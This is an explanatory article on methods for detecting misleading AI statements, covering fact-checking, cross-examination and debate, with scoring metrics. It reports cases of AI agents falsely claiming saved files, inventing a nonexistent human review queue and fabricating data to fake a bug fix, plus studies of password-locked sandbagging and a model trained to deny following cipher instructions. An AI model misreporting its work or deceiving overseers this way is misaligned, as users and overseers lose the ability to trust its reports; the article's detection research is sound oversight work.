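# Detecting misleading AI statements through fact-checking, cross-examination and debate

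## What counts as a misleading statement, and how a checker is scored

People act on what AI systems such as the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Grok tell them, and some of those statements are misleading. A statement is misleading if it leaves a listener with a false belief, whether it is false itself or true but selective. Most proposed methods for catching such statements adapt old human practices: looking the claim up, questioning whoever made it, or letting an opponent attack it in front of a judge. Much of this work comes from AI safety, where researchers worry about systems that know more, or reason better, than the people checking them.

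In early 2026, a user was working with a coding agent (a program that writes and runs code on someone's behalf) built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model. The agent reported that it had saved some files to disk. The user twice asked it to verify this, and it confirmed both times. In fact, the material existed only in the model's context window, the stretch of text it can work with at one time, and was lost when the software compressed that text to make room. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) include this case in *Scheming in the wild*, among 698 incidents that users posted on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They relied mostly on screenshots and acknowledge that some reports may not be authentic, so the case is safer to treat as an illustration than as proof.

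The user could have found out by opening the folder, and so could a second program with access to the disk. Someone who had only the conversation could not. Asking the agent directly made things worse, because two confirmations gave the user more reason to believe it.

### Errors, lies and other ways to mislead

People tend to call all of this lying, which runs together at least five different things.

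An error is a false statement that was not selected for its effect on the listener. Landymore (2026), in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, describes a viral video in which ChatGPT miscounts the letter e in a word and then insists on its count when the user objects. Insisting may well entrench the false belief, but it is hard to see what anyone gains from the wrong count.

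Researchers disagree about what makes a statement a lie. In *Truthful AI*, a long proposal for truthfulness standards, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) define a lie as a false statement that a system selects strategically for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards truth. They suggest making this more precise by considering many nearby worlds in which the facts differ a little, or in which the speaker has learnt different things. The statement is a lie if it changes with whatever benefits the speaker and hardly changes with the facts. This definition does not depend on what the speaker believes. In *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) instead define a lie as a statement that the model believes to be false.

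The second definition is closer to ordinary speech, but applying it requires showing what a model believes. In one set-up, Wang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 3.7 multiple-choice questions in two versions, one neutral and one in which the user reveals a harmful purpose. They kept the questions that the model answered correctly in the neutral version and wrongly in the other, and counted the wrong answers as lies because the model evidently knew the right ones. In another set-up, they trained the same model to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contains a password, and it is less clear whether the model believes the wrong answers it gives without the password. When the researchers continued the conversation, the model described its wrong solutions as wrong 77% of the time, but it also described 40% of its correct ones as wrong. The researchers had full control over how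 the model learnt to behave, far more than a user with only a chat window has, yet they call this evidence significant but not definitive.

A negligent falsehood is a statement that an AI system could feasibly have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false, whatever its intent. Evans and colleagues argue that, because nobody knows every truth, a standard can only forbid statements that are too likely to be false. The threshold depends on the setting and on how confident the statement sounds, so a claim that is more likely true than not can still fail if the system presents it as certain. They then excuse statements that no current AI system could have recognised as false with the information available. In one of their examples, a system that sells hats claims that they block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only the UVB part. The claim is negligent if nearly every other system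 in that trade would describe the hats more accurately or admit to not knowing.

A selective truth misleads without containing a false sentence. Suppose a user asks whether minimum wages reduce employment, and the assistant accurately reports four surveys of economists that support one answer but omits the five that support the other. The user is misled, but a fact-checker finds nothing to correct. Evans and colleagues want AI systems to avoid selective truths too, but they leave them out of the standard they would enforce because nobody has a precise test for them. They hope users can expose such omissions by asking follow-up questions.

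A system can also make false reports about its own actions, like the files that the agent never saved. This category is defined by subject, so a report in it may also be an error, a lie or a negligent falsehood. It deserves a separate name because checking these reports takes different evidence. To find out whether a program wrote a file, a checker needs the disk or a log rather than an encyclopedia. In a longer-running case from Shaffer Shane and colleagues, Grok spent months giving a user ticket numbers and review times for edits that it claimed to be passing to human staff at its developer, xAI, although no such review queue existed. When the user confronted it, Grok's reply included the words "the truth is, I don't", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Engaging In Deceptive And Scheming Behaviour* (2026). Pretended work of this sort was the most common type of deception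 that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found.

### Why negligence and not intent

Human rules against lying rely heavily on intent, but Evans and colleagues don't apply that standard to AI, partly for practical reasons. Checking for dishonesty requires identifying what a system believes, and a developer who wanted room to deceive could build a system to which the notion of belief hardly applies. Responsibility can also be lost between the parts of a system. A company's spokesperson may sincerely repeat something that her colleagues know to be false, and a network of AI components could do the same without any component contradicting its own beliefs.

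One argument for judging an AI's statements by whether they are true, rather than whether the system believes them, concerns incentives. Suppose training rewards a system for a useful falsehood and punishes it for saying what it does not believe. The system can satisfy both pressures by coming to believe the falsehood. It then passes every honesty check, but the listener is no better off. It would still fail a test of whether the statement is true.

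Confessions do not establish intent either. A coding agent called CofounderGPT repeatedly reported that it had fixed a bug and then invented data to make the fix look real. Common Dreams' *‘Caught Red-Handed’* (2026) quotes the agent's explanation from the user's screenshot: "I didn't think of it as lying when I did it". This may accurately describe what happened inside the system, or it may only be a plausible reply to an angry customer. An evaluator assessing negligence doesn't need to know which, because the agent could have tested whether the bug was still there.

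Courts already reason somewhat like this about companies. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, was looking for a flight on Air Canada's website when its chatbot suggested that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after travelling. The airline did not allow this. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ruled in his favour. CTV News' *Air Canada's chatbot gave a B.C. man the wrong information* reports that he was awarded $650.88 for negligent misrepresentation, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to keep the chatbot accurate. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, Air Canada admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading but pointed out that the same message linked to the correct policy. *A Word of Caution*, a commentary by the law firm McMillan, notes that the ruling does not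 make clear whether the chatbot used AI. That hardly matters for a test of reasonable care. The parallel is loose, though, because the tribunal examined the care that a company took, whereas Evans and colleagues would compare the statement with what AI systems of the day could recognise.

That comparison cannot depend on how capable the system was, since companies could then escape blame by releasing weak ones. Evans and colleagues suggest looking at what similar systems would have said in the same position, but this fails where one product dominates a market or where every seller's system has the same incentive to exaggerate. As an alternative, they propose a benchmark group of AI systems that score statements for accuracy. A statement would count as negligent if both the evaluators and the benchmark group scored it below a set threshold.

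A system can meet the negligence standard and still mislead a listener, either with a falsehood that current AI could not have recognized or with a selective truth. Negligence is a good basis for blame, but it is too narrow for someone who only wants to know whether to believe a statement.

Evans and colleagues divide evaluation into certification, before release, and adjudication, after it. In certification, an evaluator tests the whole system and passes it only if it meets the standard. In adjudication, somebody reports a statement and the evaluator decides whether it, or the system as a whole, broke the standard. Certification can prevent harm, but if a system states a negligent falsehood on one input in 1,000, the certifier needs thousands of test inputs to estimate that rate. That is more than people can practically assess by hand, and the inputs have to resemble what real users will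 type. A system might also be more truthful with an automated tester than with a person. Adjudication avoids these problems because it works on real conversations, but it depends on reports, and people who believe a misleading statement seldom report it. Evans and colleagues would therefore also search some of the first conversations after release, where users consent, and would keep expensive investigations for the cases that cheaper ones leave in doubt.

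### The judge and the two gaps

The judge is the person or AI model that decides whether to accept a statement. To measure how good a judge is, researchers score its verdicts against ground truth, meaning answers established independently of the judge. This is easy enough in an experiment, because the researchers choose questions whose answers they know and keep those answers from the judge. Outside the laboratory, ground truth is often missing where it would be most useful. Wang and colleagues point to systems that have information no human has, or private information about their own goals. In those cases, nobody has an independent answer to score the verdict against.

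A judge can be at a disadvantage in two ways. With an information gap, the judge lacks evidence that the system has. Wang and colleagues created a clear example by training a model to follow instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny that it was following any. Even a very capable overseer cannot tell whether the denial is honest without being able to read the cipher. With a capability gap, the judge sees the same evidence as the system but reasons less well. For example, a judge may have every line of a long proof but be unable to follow it well enough to tell whether it is valid.

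Information gaps and capability gaps need different remedies. Giving the judge the missing document closes an information gap, but it doesn't help with a capability gap, where the judge has to either reject claims that may be right or accept claims that may be wrong. Real cases often involve both gaps, and good results with one are weak evidence of good results with the other.

There are three main ways to help a judge. Claim-by-claim fact-checking splits a text into single claims and tests each against outside sources. Cross-examination puts follow-up questions to the system that made the statement, to draw out contradictions or an admission. In a debate, two AI systems argue against each other before the judge, so each has a reason to point out what the other got wrong or left out. In the case of the unsaved files, the user's brief questioning did not work, but looking in the folder would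 have. A debate opponent would have helped only if it could see the disk.

### Misses, false alarms and precision

A judge or an automated checker can err by accepting a misleading statement (a miss) or rejecting a sound one (a false alarm). How much each error matters in practice depends on the base rate, the share of statements that are misleading.

Suppose a checker reviews 10,000 statements, of which 200 (2%) are misleading and 9,800 are sound. It catches 80% of the misleading statements and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. That means it catches 160 misleading statements and misses 40. It also raises 490 false alarms, because there are so many sound statements that even a 5% error rate produces a lot of them. Of its 650 flags, 160 are correct, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 25%.

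Catching more of the misleading statements would barely raise precision. A checker that caught all 200, with the same false-alarm rate, would have a precision of only 29%. For a checker that catches 160 to be right in half of its flags, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.6%.

The search by Shaffer Shane and colleagues shows one way to look for rare cases. They collected 3,391,950 posts and had a cheap model screen them, telling it that including a borderline post was far better than missing a relevant one. It passed 183,420. A stronger model with a stricter prompt kept 895 of those, about one in 200, and merging duplicates left 698 incidents. The researchers had no ground truth, so they compared the stronger model's scores with those of two human reviewers on a sample of 52 posts. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.77 between the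 model and the reviewers' consensus, and 0.70 between the two reviewers. So the model can stand in for these reviewers fairly well, though this does not show that the reviewers were right.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are correct, is a poor measure of a checker when misleading statements are rare. The checker in the example is 94.7% accurate, but one that never flags anything would be 98% accurate. Researchers therefore often report one of two other measures.

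Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of misleading statements that the checker catches and the share of sound statements that it lets through. Here it is 87.5%, the average of 80% and 95%. The checker that never flags anything gets 50%.

Macro-F1 also takes precision into account. For the misleading statements, F1 combines precision and the share caught into one score between 0 and 1, which is low if either is low. Macro-F1 averages this score with the F1 for the sound statements, so the rare group counts as much as the common one. In the example, F1 is about 0.38 for the misleading statements and 0.97 for the sound ones, so macro-F1 is 0.67.

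The table applies the same checker to a second set of 10,000 statements, half of which mislead.

| | 2% mislead | 50% mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading statements caught | 160 of 200 | 4,000 of 5,000 |
| False alarms | 490 of 9,800 | 250 of 5,000 |
| Precision | 25% | 94% |
| Plain accuracy | 94.7% | 87.5% |
| Balanced accuracy | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |

Balanced accuracy does not change with the base rate, the share of statements that are misleading. This makes it convenient for comparing judges, but it can't be used to predict how many flags will be wrong. Macro-F1 does change with the base rate, so two macro-F1 scores are comparable only if their test sets had similar base rates. A checker that does well on an evenly split test can still overwhelm its users with false alarms when it runs on ordinary traffic.

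## Checking claims against outside sources

The most direct way to test a statement is to look it up, which a fact-checker can do without relying on the system that made it. This is harder with AI systems because they usually make several statements at once.

Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected answers from eleven language models to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media. Asked whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan, one model replied that there is normally a fee and that the number to dial is 119. The number is right, but ambulances in Japan are free, so a single verdict can't cover the whole reply. The answers contained 11.3 claims on average, and about one in five of the claims that the annotators could settle was false.

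### From a text to a score

Language models do most of the splitting, and they seem to do it well. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a checker for answers to veterinary questions, reports problems in 11 of 120 text segments checked by hand. In five of these, the new claim differed slightly in meaning from the original. Others were not fully split, or kept a pronoun with nothing to refer to. Correcting bad splits barely changed the scores.

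Splitting a claim cleanly into sub-claims can still hurt the final verdict. According to *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting improves accuracy when each sub-claim has its own evidence and a reliable verdict, but it can be useless or harmful when the evidence is coarse or the verdicts are noisy. Too little splitting is also risky. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes checkers that treat a statement with several parts as one unit and accept it when the evidence supports only some of those parts. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the work it covers that guarantees a claim's truth is preserved when it is split.

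A rewriting step is then supposed to restore any context needed to check each claim. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, give the example of a claim that Taylor Hackford directed "the film", which nobody can check without knowing which film. *TriQua* (2026) tests the rewritten claim by having a model read it alone and look for words that point to something outside it. A claim containing such a word fails if the original text makes clear what the word refers to, and passes if the original is just as vague.

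A claim can be missing context even when nothing in its wording shows it. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) discusses a claim about John Smith's position on government regulation that has been taken out of context. A checker might find evidence that he opposes regulating AI or healthcare and call the claim false, even though this evidence doesn't contradict the sentence the claim came from. The paper proposes measuring how a claim's wording affects the verdict, instead of asking whether the claim looks complete.

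The next step is to find evidence, and the result depends on the date and on which sources the checker accepts. Niwa and colleagues gave every claim a reference time, because the answers to 46% of their questions can change over time. They accepted only pages from 1,397 domains that an outside institution had vetted in some way, such as government sites and members of Japan's newspaper association, and they excluded two fact-checking sites that might have revealed the verdict. Even with about nine candidate pages per claim, their three professional annotators could neither confirm nor refute 29% of the claims.

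A judge model can reach the wrong verdict even when it has good evidence. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a judge with 27 billion parameters answered "not enough information" on 59 of 105 claims whose correct label was "supported". One of these claims named two men sentenced to jail for throwing bacon at a mosque, and the judge did not confirm it because none of the passages named them. That caution is arguably reasonable, but it causes a false alarm if the user treats every unconfirmed claim as suspect. The opposite mistake is to accept evidence that is only on the same topic as the claim. To prevent this, *The Warrant Gap* (2026) requires a passage that entails the full claim, and has a separate label for evidence about the wrong person, organisation or event.

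False alarms can far outnumber correct flags. *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users* (2026) compares ratings by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini with the verdicts of PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation. At one threshold, the model flagged 92.3% of the false or mostly false claims, but also nearly half of the true or mostly true ones. At those rates, checking 10,000 statements, 200 of them misleading, would produce about 185 correct flags and 4,700 false alarms. Ordinary statements are probably less contentious than the ones PolitiFact selects, so there might be fewer false alarms in practice.

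A wrong verdict can also be worse than no verdict. Han, Ma and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Detection* that when their automated checker was right, its explanations persuaded people about as well as human experts did. When it was wrong, its explanations could reinforce a misconception even if people also saw an accurate human explanation.

Finally, the checker combines the verdicts. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined a widely used score as the share of claims that a chosen source supports:

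f(y) = (number of claims in y that C supports) ÷ (number of claims in y)

Here y is one response and C is the source, such as Wikipedia. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the prompts it answers. The formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a claim, that every claim matters equally, and that the pieces of information in C neither conflict nor overlap. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source successor, restates these assumptions.

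Weighting all claims equally is the easiest of these to criticize. If the reply about the ambulance contained eleven claims and only the one about the fee was false, it would score 91% despite answering the question incorrectly. Niwa and colleagues classed a quarter of their claims as direct answers to the question, and all six models they tested as checkers were less accurate on these than on the supplementary claims.

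A system can also raise its score by saying less. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and the share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at about 100 words to 90.5% at about 500. Refusals are not penalized, because the average leaves out prompts without a response. Min and colleagues recommend reporting the refusal rate and the number of claims next to the score.

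### FActScore, SAFE and human raters

Min and colleagues built FActScore around biographies, because these contain specific claims that Wikipedia usually covers. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people, and human annotators checked each claim against Wikipedia. ChatGPT scored 58.3%. PerplexityAI, which could search the web, scored only 71.5%. Its citations were little help in spotting errors, because 36.0% of its supported sentences had a citation and so did 37.6% of its unsupported ones. When two annotators checked the same text, they agreed on 88% to 96% of the claims, depending on the system.

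The automated version retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether each claim is true. For each of the three systems, at least one variant came within two percentage points of the score from human annotators. Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections cancel out in an average, so a method can be good for ranking systems and still be unreliable on individual claims. The variant that used ChatGPT as the judge was better on individual claims, but its mistakes were mostly acceptances of unsupported claims, which inflated its overall score.

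SAFE, from 2024, replaced the single Wikipedia page with Google Search. It splits the response into claims, rewrites each one to stand alone, drops those irrelevant to the question, runs five searches per claim by default, and judges the claim from the results. Zhao and colleagues compared SAFE with FActScore and their own checker, BAFE, on 786 claims from biographies. They used the majority verdict of three annotators with full internet access as the ground truth. FActScore matched it on 70.0% of the claims, SAFE on 84.5% and BAFE on 89.3%.

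Part of FActScore's deficit comes from how it defines a supported claim rather than from poor judgement. An actor's Wikipedia page may not name the director of one of his films, so a checker that uses only that page will mark a true claim about the director as unsupported. BAFE checks Wikipedia first and runs one Google search if the claim fails there. It was more accurate than SAFE at about a seventh of the cost, and Zhao and colleagues suggest that SAFE's additional searches mostly returned duplicates and noise.

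### Checkers for long research reports

Biographies are easy to check compared with the long research reports that AI systems now write. These reports combine many papers, so there may be no single sentence anywhere that confirms a given claim. Checking the report's own citations is not enough. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out that this misses claims without a citation, and that a cited source could support a claim but be wrong itself.

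Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, tested several checkers on 621 claims from 15 such reports in five fields. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, reads the whole report and plans a range of searches. It summarises the documents it finds, then searches each document for details that the summary left out, and runs more web searches if the evidence is still insufficient. It judges whole sentences, to avoid errors from splitting them, and a sentence fails if any part fails. The table compares DeepFact-Eval with SAFE, with VeriScore, a similar checker that also relies on search snippets, and with GPT-Researcher, a research agent that the team repurposed as a checker.

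| Checker | Model | Accuracy | Supported claims accepted | Accepted claims that were supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | GPT-4.1 | 52.5% | 37.0% | 71.9% |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | 55.9% | 40.6% | 76.3% |
| GPT-Researcher | GPT-4.1 | 69.1% | 98.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | 83.4% | 88.2% | 85.7% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | 87.2% | 91.9% | 87.9% |

About 59% of the test claims were supported, based on Huang and colleagues' counts, so a checker that accepted every claim would have been more accurate than SAFE and VeriScore. Both often call a claim unsupported just because the search found nothing useful, whereas GPT-Researcher accepts loosely related material as support and accepts most of the unsupported claims. DeepFact-Eval is much better balanced, but with GPT-4.1 it still accepts more than a fifth of the unsupported claims. It also costs $1.16 per claim, or $232 for a report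 with 200 claims. Checking claims in groups of ten reduces the cost to $0.21 per claim, with 76.3% accuracy.

The ground truth in this experiment may be unreliable. Huang and colleagues first asked PhD-level specialists to check claims from reports in their own fields, and hid among them some claims whose answers were already known. The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have accepted many errors.

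Huang and colleagues then had AI checkers challenge the specialists' verdicts with evidence, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. After three rounds, accuracy on the hidden claims was 90.9%. This is encouraging for human oversight, since people seem to be better at weighing a specific objection than at finding the error alone. But DeepFact-Eval was the checker in two of the three rounds, so it helped determine the labels it was later scored against. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that repeated updates could tune the benchmark to a checker's tendencies. On two older test sets that it had no part in labelling, DeepFact-Eval agreed with the labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. These figures rose to 94.7% and 93.0% after Huang and colleagues re-examined the disagreements and set aside those they attributed to faulty labels.

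Fact-checking can be more accurate in narrow fields with authoritative data. *SoK* describes VeriFin, which links financial claims to filed company data and uses a program to check their logic and arithmetic. VeriFin accepted none of 600 incorrect test claims, while the comparison systems accepted between 6 and 92.

### True sentences that tell a false story

Even a checker that made no mistakes on single claims could approve a misleading text. Suppose a user asks about a dispute over the water supply in a small town, and an assistant replies with these five sentences:

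1. The water company switched to a new disinfectant in March.
2. Forty pupils at the primary school fell ill in March.
3. Parents complained about the taste of the tap water.
4. The council ordered independent tests of the water.
5. The director of the water company resigned in April.

All five claims are true, but the reply omits that the pupils fell ill a week before the switch, that health inspectors traced the illness to undercooked chicken in the school canteen, and that the director left for a better job. A reader will probably conclude that the new disinfectant poisoned the children and that the director lost his job over it. Because the reply never states either conclusion, a checker that splits it into claims gives it 5 out of 5. Restoring each claim's context from the reply does not help, because every sentence already makes sense by itself.

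The false impression comes partly from the order of sentences 1 and 2 and partly from leaving out the canteen. A better source would not fix the score, because the formula does not account for what a reader infers from the claims together. Min and colleagues warned that FActScore may not suit text with intentional or implicit deception. They also show a biography of Mary I of England that is factually accurate but never explains how she returned to the line of succession and became queen.

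In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) tested checkers on texts that put events in a false order. They took 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes and had GPT-4o mini break each one into events and rewrite it with the events in a different order. In one example, a woman called Amy leaves Mike after he is violent and later goes out with John. The altered version puts the outing first, so that it seems to provoke the violence.

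The checkers had the original book text or episode transcript, and had to score accurate summaries higher than altered ones. Zheng and colleagues measured this with the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a checker scores a randomly chosen accurate text above a randomly chosen altered one. Guessing would give 50%. FActScore got 50.45%, checkers that split the text into sentences did slightly better at 52% to 57%, and GPT-4o mini got 64.23% when it read the whole text at once.

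The models in this test were small or are now old, so the result for whole texts may understate what current systems can do. But a stronger model would not help FActScore distinguish the two versions, because it would verify the individual claims more reliably and so give both versions full marks.

Zheng and colleagues tried to repair the method by adding order to the score. Their checker, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions and calculates

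score = w × E × O + (1 − w) × D

where w is the share of claims that describe events, E and D are the shares of events and descriptions that the source supports, and O is 1 minus the share of event pairs in the wrong order. In the water example all five claims are events and all are true, so w and E are both 1. Five events make ten pairs, and only the switch and the illness are reversed, so O is 0.9 and the whole reply scores 0.9. The one reversal that creates the false story costs a tenth of the score, and the missing canteen costs nothing.

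This may be why DoveScore improved so little on the alternatives. It averaged 65.25%, one point above GPT-4o mini reading the whole text, and only 57.87% on the texts with the fewest reversals. Those texts are the hardest to catch, and a deceptive system would have no reason to shuffle more than necessary.

Detecting omissions requires a different test, because the checker has to notice what a claim leaves out. *The Missing Parts* (Tang, Wang and Tung, 2025) collects about 15,000 political claims from PolitiFact, each labelled true, half-true or false. In one illustration, a politician says unemployment is at its lowest in half a century and that this proves the government's policies are working. Official statistics confirm the number, so an ordinary checker answers "true". But the claim omits that most of the new jobs were part-time or gig work and that many discouraged workers were no longer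 counted.

The TRACER method first separates the evidence a claim mentions from the evidence it leaves out. It then infers what the speaker wants the audience to conclude and lists the assumptions this conclusion depends on. If the conclusion would fail without one of these assumptions, TRACER looks for omitted evidence that bears on that assumption. This step can change a claim's rating from true to half-true or false.

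Adding TRACER to one existing checker raised its F1 score for half-truths from 44.4 to 60.5, and adding it to a second raised the score from 52.8 to 60.2. Nearly all of the improvement came from catching more half-truths. The first checker found 67% of them, up from 38%. Its precision hardly changed, so about 45% of the claims it called half-true were still something else. The test was also easier than real use because the evidence came from PolitiFact's own articles, in which a journalist had already explained what was missing.

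A judge that is offered a suitable verdict may still not use it. *Cherry-pick Override* (2026) gave language models a separate category for claims that are literally true but omit context that would change the impression they give, and told the models not to treat such claims as refuted. The models used the category less often than they should have. *Debating the Unspoken* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has AI agents in opposing roles search for omissions, a form of debate.

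Measuring how much a text leaves out would not solve the problem either. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), which examines what happens to the facts of a news story when several AI systems discuss it, reports that losing a caveat or a piece of counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading, even if there are many of them. The water example would still mislead if the assistant added ten more true sentences about the disinfectant.

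Vagueness has a similar effect. *CAAFC* (2026) includes a claim by Keir Starmer that living standards fell and people were worse off at the end of the last British government than at the beginning. Google's Gemma model labelled it true because falling GDP per person supported both parts. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact said it was unclear which period or measure of living standards he meant.

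### An independent source and a settled question

Claim-by-claim checking works best when someone outside the system has already established and published the answer. The formula measures only whether C supports a claim, so any fault in C directly affects the score.

Min and colleagues asked ChatGPT to judge claims from biographies it had written. Without looking anything up, it estimated that 90.1% of the claims were true, while human annotators had found that 58.3% were. When the researchers gave it passages from Wikipedia, its estimate fell to 65.1%.

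Retrieval loses much of this benefit if the page it finds is AI-written. Suppose a model invents a date, somebody publishes the text, and a checker later finds that page. The date now has support, and if other sites have copied it, the checker sees several sources that all go back to one mistake. The allowlist that Niwa and colleagues used reduces the risk by excluding anonymous pages and blogs. But it selects pages by publisher, and a newspaper or a company can publish AI-written text too. A checker would have to trace where each page got its information, which is much harder than finding a matching sentence.

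Checking new claims can fail for a different reason: if nobody has settled a question, even a perfect search finds nothing that decides it. Huang and colleagues note that their checker can only compare claims with existing literature and cannot run an experiment when existing studies are lacking or conflict. Their scoring also merges "contradicted" with "inconclusive", so a real discovery and an invented one can both be scored as unsupported. A claim's absence from the records is good evidence against it only when those records are complete. A court citation that appears in no register of cases is almost certainly fabricated, but an event from this morning may be real and still missing from every source the checker searches.

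Outside sources are least useful when a system makes claims about its own actions, as the coding agent did about its unsaved files. A fact-checker could confirm that the software can save files without learning whether it saved these particular files. Even an activity log helps only if the agent cannot alter it, since otherwise the log isn't an independent source.

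## Questioning the system that made the statement

When no outside source can settle a claim, a checker can still cross-examine the system that made it. Lawyers and police officers question people this way because a false story takes effort to keep consistent.

A truthful witness can answer an unexpected question from memory, while a liar has to invent an answer that fits everything said so far and remember it afterwards. According to *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues*, a research review, liars avoid unnecessary detail because it makes a false story unwieldy and may give them away. *Advancing Lie Detection by Inducing Cognitive Load on Liars* describes an experiment in which pairs of people either lied or told the truth about having had lunch together. All the pairs prepared for the interview but did not expect questions such as who arrived first or who sat closest to the door.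 Observers could use mismatches between partners' answers to pick out liars.

People are poor at telling truths from lies unaided. *Unanticipated questions can yield unanticipated outcomes in investigative interviews* cites an analysis of 206 studies in which judges did so with 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing. It is unclear how much skilled questioning improves accuracy. One analysis found that training in methods that make lying more demanding raised it to about 70%, but a second analysis of the same data found a much smaller advantage.

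A plain denial also gives a questioner few details to ask about. *False Identity Detection Using Complex Sentences* reports that unexpected questions, combined with measurements such as response time and mouse movements, identified people using a false identity with about 95% accuracy. But it notes that such questions can't be used on someone who only says "I did not do it". This seriously limits questioning as a way to check AI, since many of the statements that matter most are denials.

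A language model avoids most of the effort that gives human liars away. It rereads the conversation each time it replies, so it does not have to remember its story, and it can describe an invented event as fluently as a real one. However, Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *How to Catch an AI Liar* that a tester can reset a conversation with a model and replay it in different ways. Nobody can do this with a human suspect. It is like questioning any number of witnesses separately. Details that the model makes up will probably vary between replays, while facts that it has learnt well should stay the same.

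### A speaker that is sincerely wrong

*LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) automated cross-examination with two language models, an examiner and an examinee. The examiner receives a claim by the examinee and writes questions about it, which the examinee answers one at a time. After reading the answers, the examiner can ask follow-up questions, for up to five turns. It then has to call the claim correct or incorrect. If it gives neither verdict, which happened in 9% to 15% of cases, the procedure rejects the claim.

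In one example, the examinee claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When the examiner asks who the Greek god of marriage is, the examinee answers Hymenaeus and describes Hera as the goddess of marriage. The examiner rejects the original claim.

The examiner has no access to outside sources. In two of the three set-ups, the same model plays both roles with different prompts, so the examiner has no information that the examinee lacks. The method relies on the model giving inconsistent answers when it is uncertain.

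Cohen and colleagues tested this on up to 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks of factual knowledge. The table shows the results when the 2023 version of ChatGPT examined its own claims three times and the majority verdict counted. Recall is the share of false claims that the examiner rejected. The last column gives the recall of a much simpler method, asking the model whether it is sure.

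| Benchmark | Claims that were false | Precision | Recall | Recall of "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA | 19.1% | 86.6% | 75.8% | 25.2% |
| TriviaQA | 22.8% | 84.5% | 80.8% | 17.9% |
| Natural Questions | 46.7% | 82.3% | 76.1% | 29.1% |
| PopQA | 54.4% | 87.0% | 84.0% | 35.7% |

The model confirmed most of its false claims when asked if it was sure, but contradicted many of them when asked about the details. A user can therefore test an answer better by asking about something that must be true if the answer is right than by asking the system to confirm it.

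Precision is high partly because so many of the claims were false. The table implies that the examiner rejected about 3% of the correct claims on LAMA and about 15% on PopQA. If 200 of 10,000 statements were misleading, as in the earlier example, those rates would reduce precision to about 36% and 10%, respectively.

It is also hard to tell how much the follow-up questions contributed. Cohen and colleagues report that removing them reduced GPT-3's F1 score on Natural Questions from 78.0 to 68.3. But the higher score came from three examinations and a vote. A single examination with follow-up questions scored only 68.5, so most of the benefit may have come from repeating the examination.

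The method fails when a model's mistakes are consistent with each other. One examinee claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices. When asked how many vertices an octahedron has, it again answered eight, and added that three edges meet at each. An octahedron has six vertices, with four edges meeting at each, so the model's answers described a cube. In a sample that Cohen and colleagues read by hand, the examinee had answered the examiner's questions incorrectly in about 80% of the cases where the examiner missed a false claim. They suggest that the model had learnt a consistent set of false facts.

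Questioning a system is much better at exposing bad guesses than misconceptions the system has learnt. A system that has learnt a popular myth may also have learnt the usual arguments for it. Further questions will only produce more of these arguments, so the checker needs to consult an outside source.

### A speaker that keeps to its lie

Cohen and colleagues also had the models produce wrong answers on purpose, and with a majority vote ChatGPT rejected 87% to 99% of its own wrong answers. But the examinee only had to answer questions about its claim and had no particular reason to defend it. Pacchiardi and colleagues found that lying models often do defend their claims. When they instructed GPT-3.5 to lie about a fact, it reaffirmed the lie under follow-up questions in more than 80% of cases, without being instructed to do so.

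Their detector uses the answers to 48 yes-or-no questions to estimate the probability that a statement was a lie, and it does not need a contradiction. The tester asks a question straight after the suspected lie, records the answer, and resets the conversation to the lie before asking the next one. None of the questions is about the claim itself. Some are about lying in general, some are factual, and others are close to nonsense, such as whether "swift idea quakes" are green. The estimate comes from a simple statistical model trained on answers that followed known lies and known truths.

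The tester doesn't need to know whether the original claim is true, which makes the method attractive when the tester knows less than the system. Pacchiardi and colleagues trained the detector only on GPT-3.5 following instructions to lie, but it also worked on other models and on a model playing a salesperson. They did not expect this and do not fully understand it. A detector that relies on an unexplained pattern could stop working without warning if the pattern changes.

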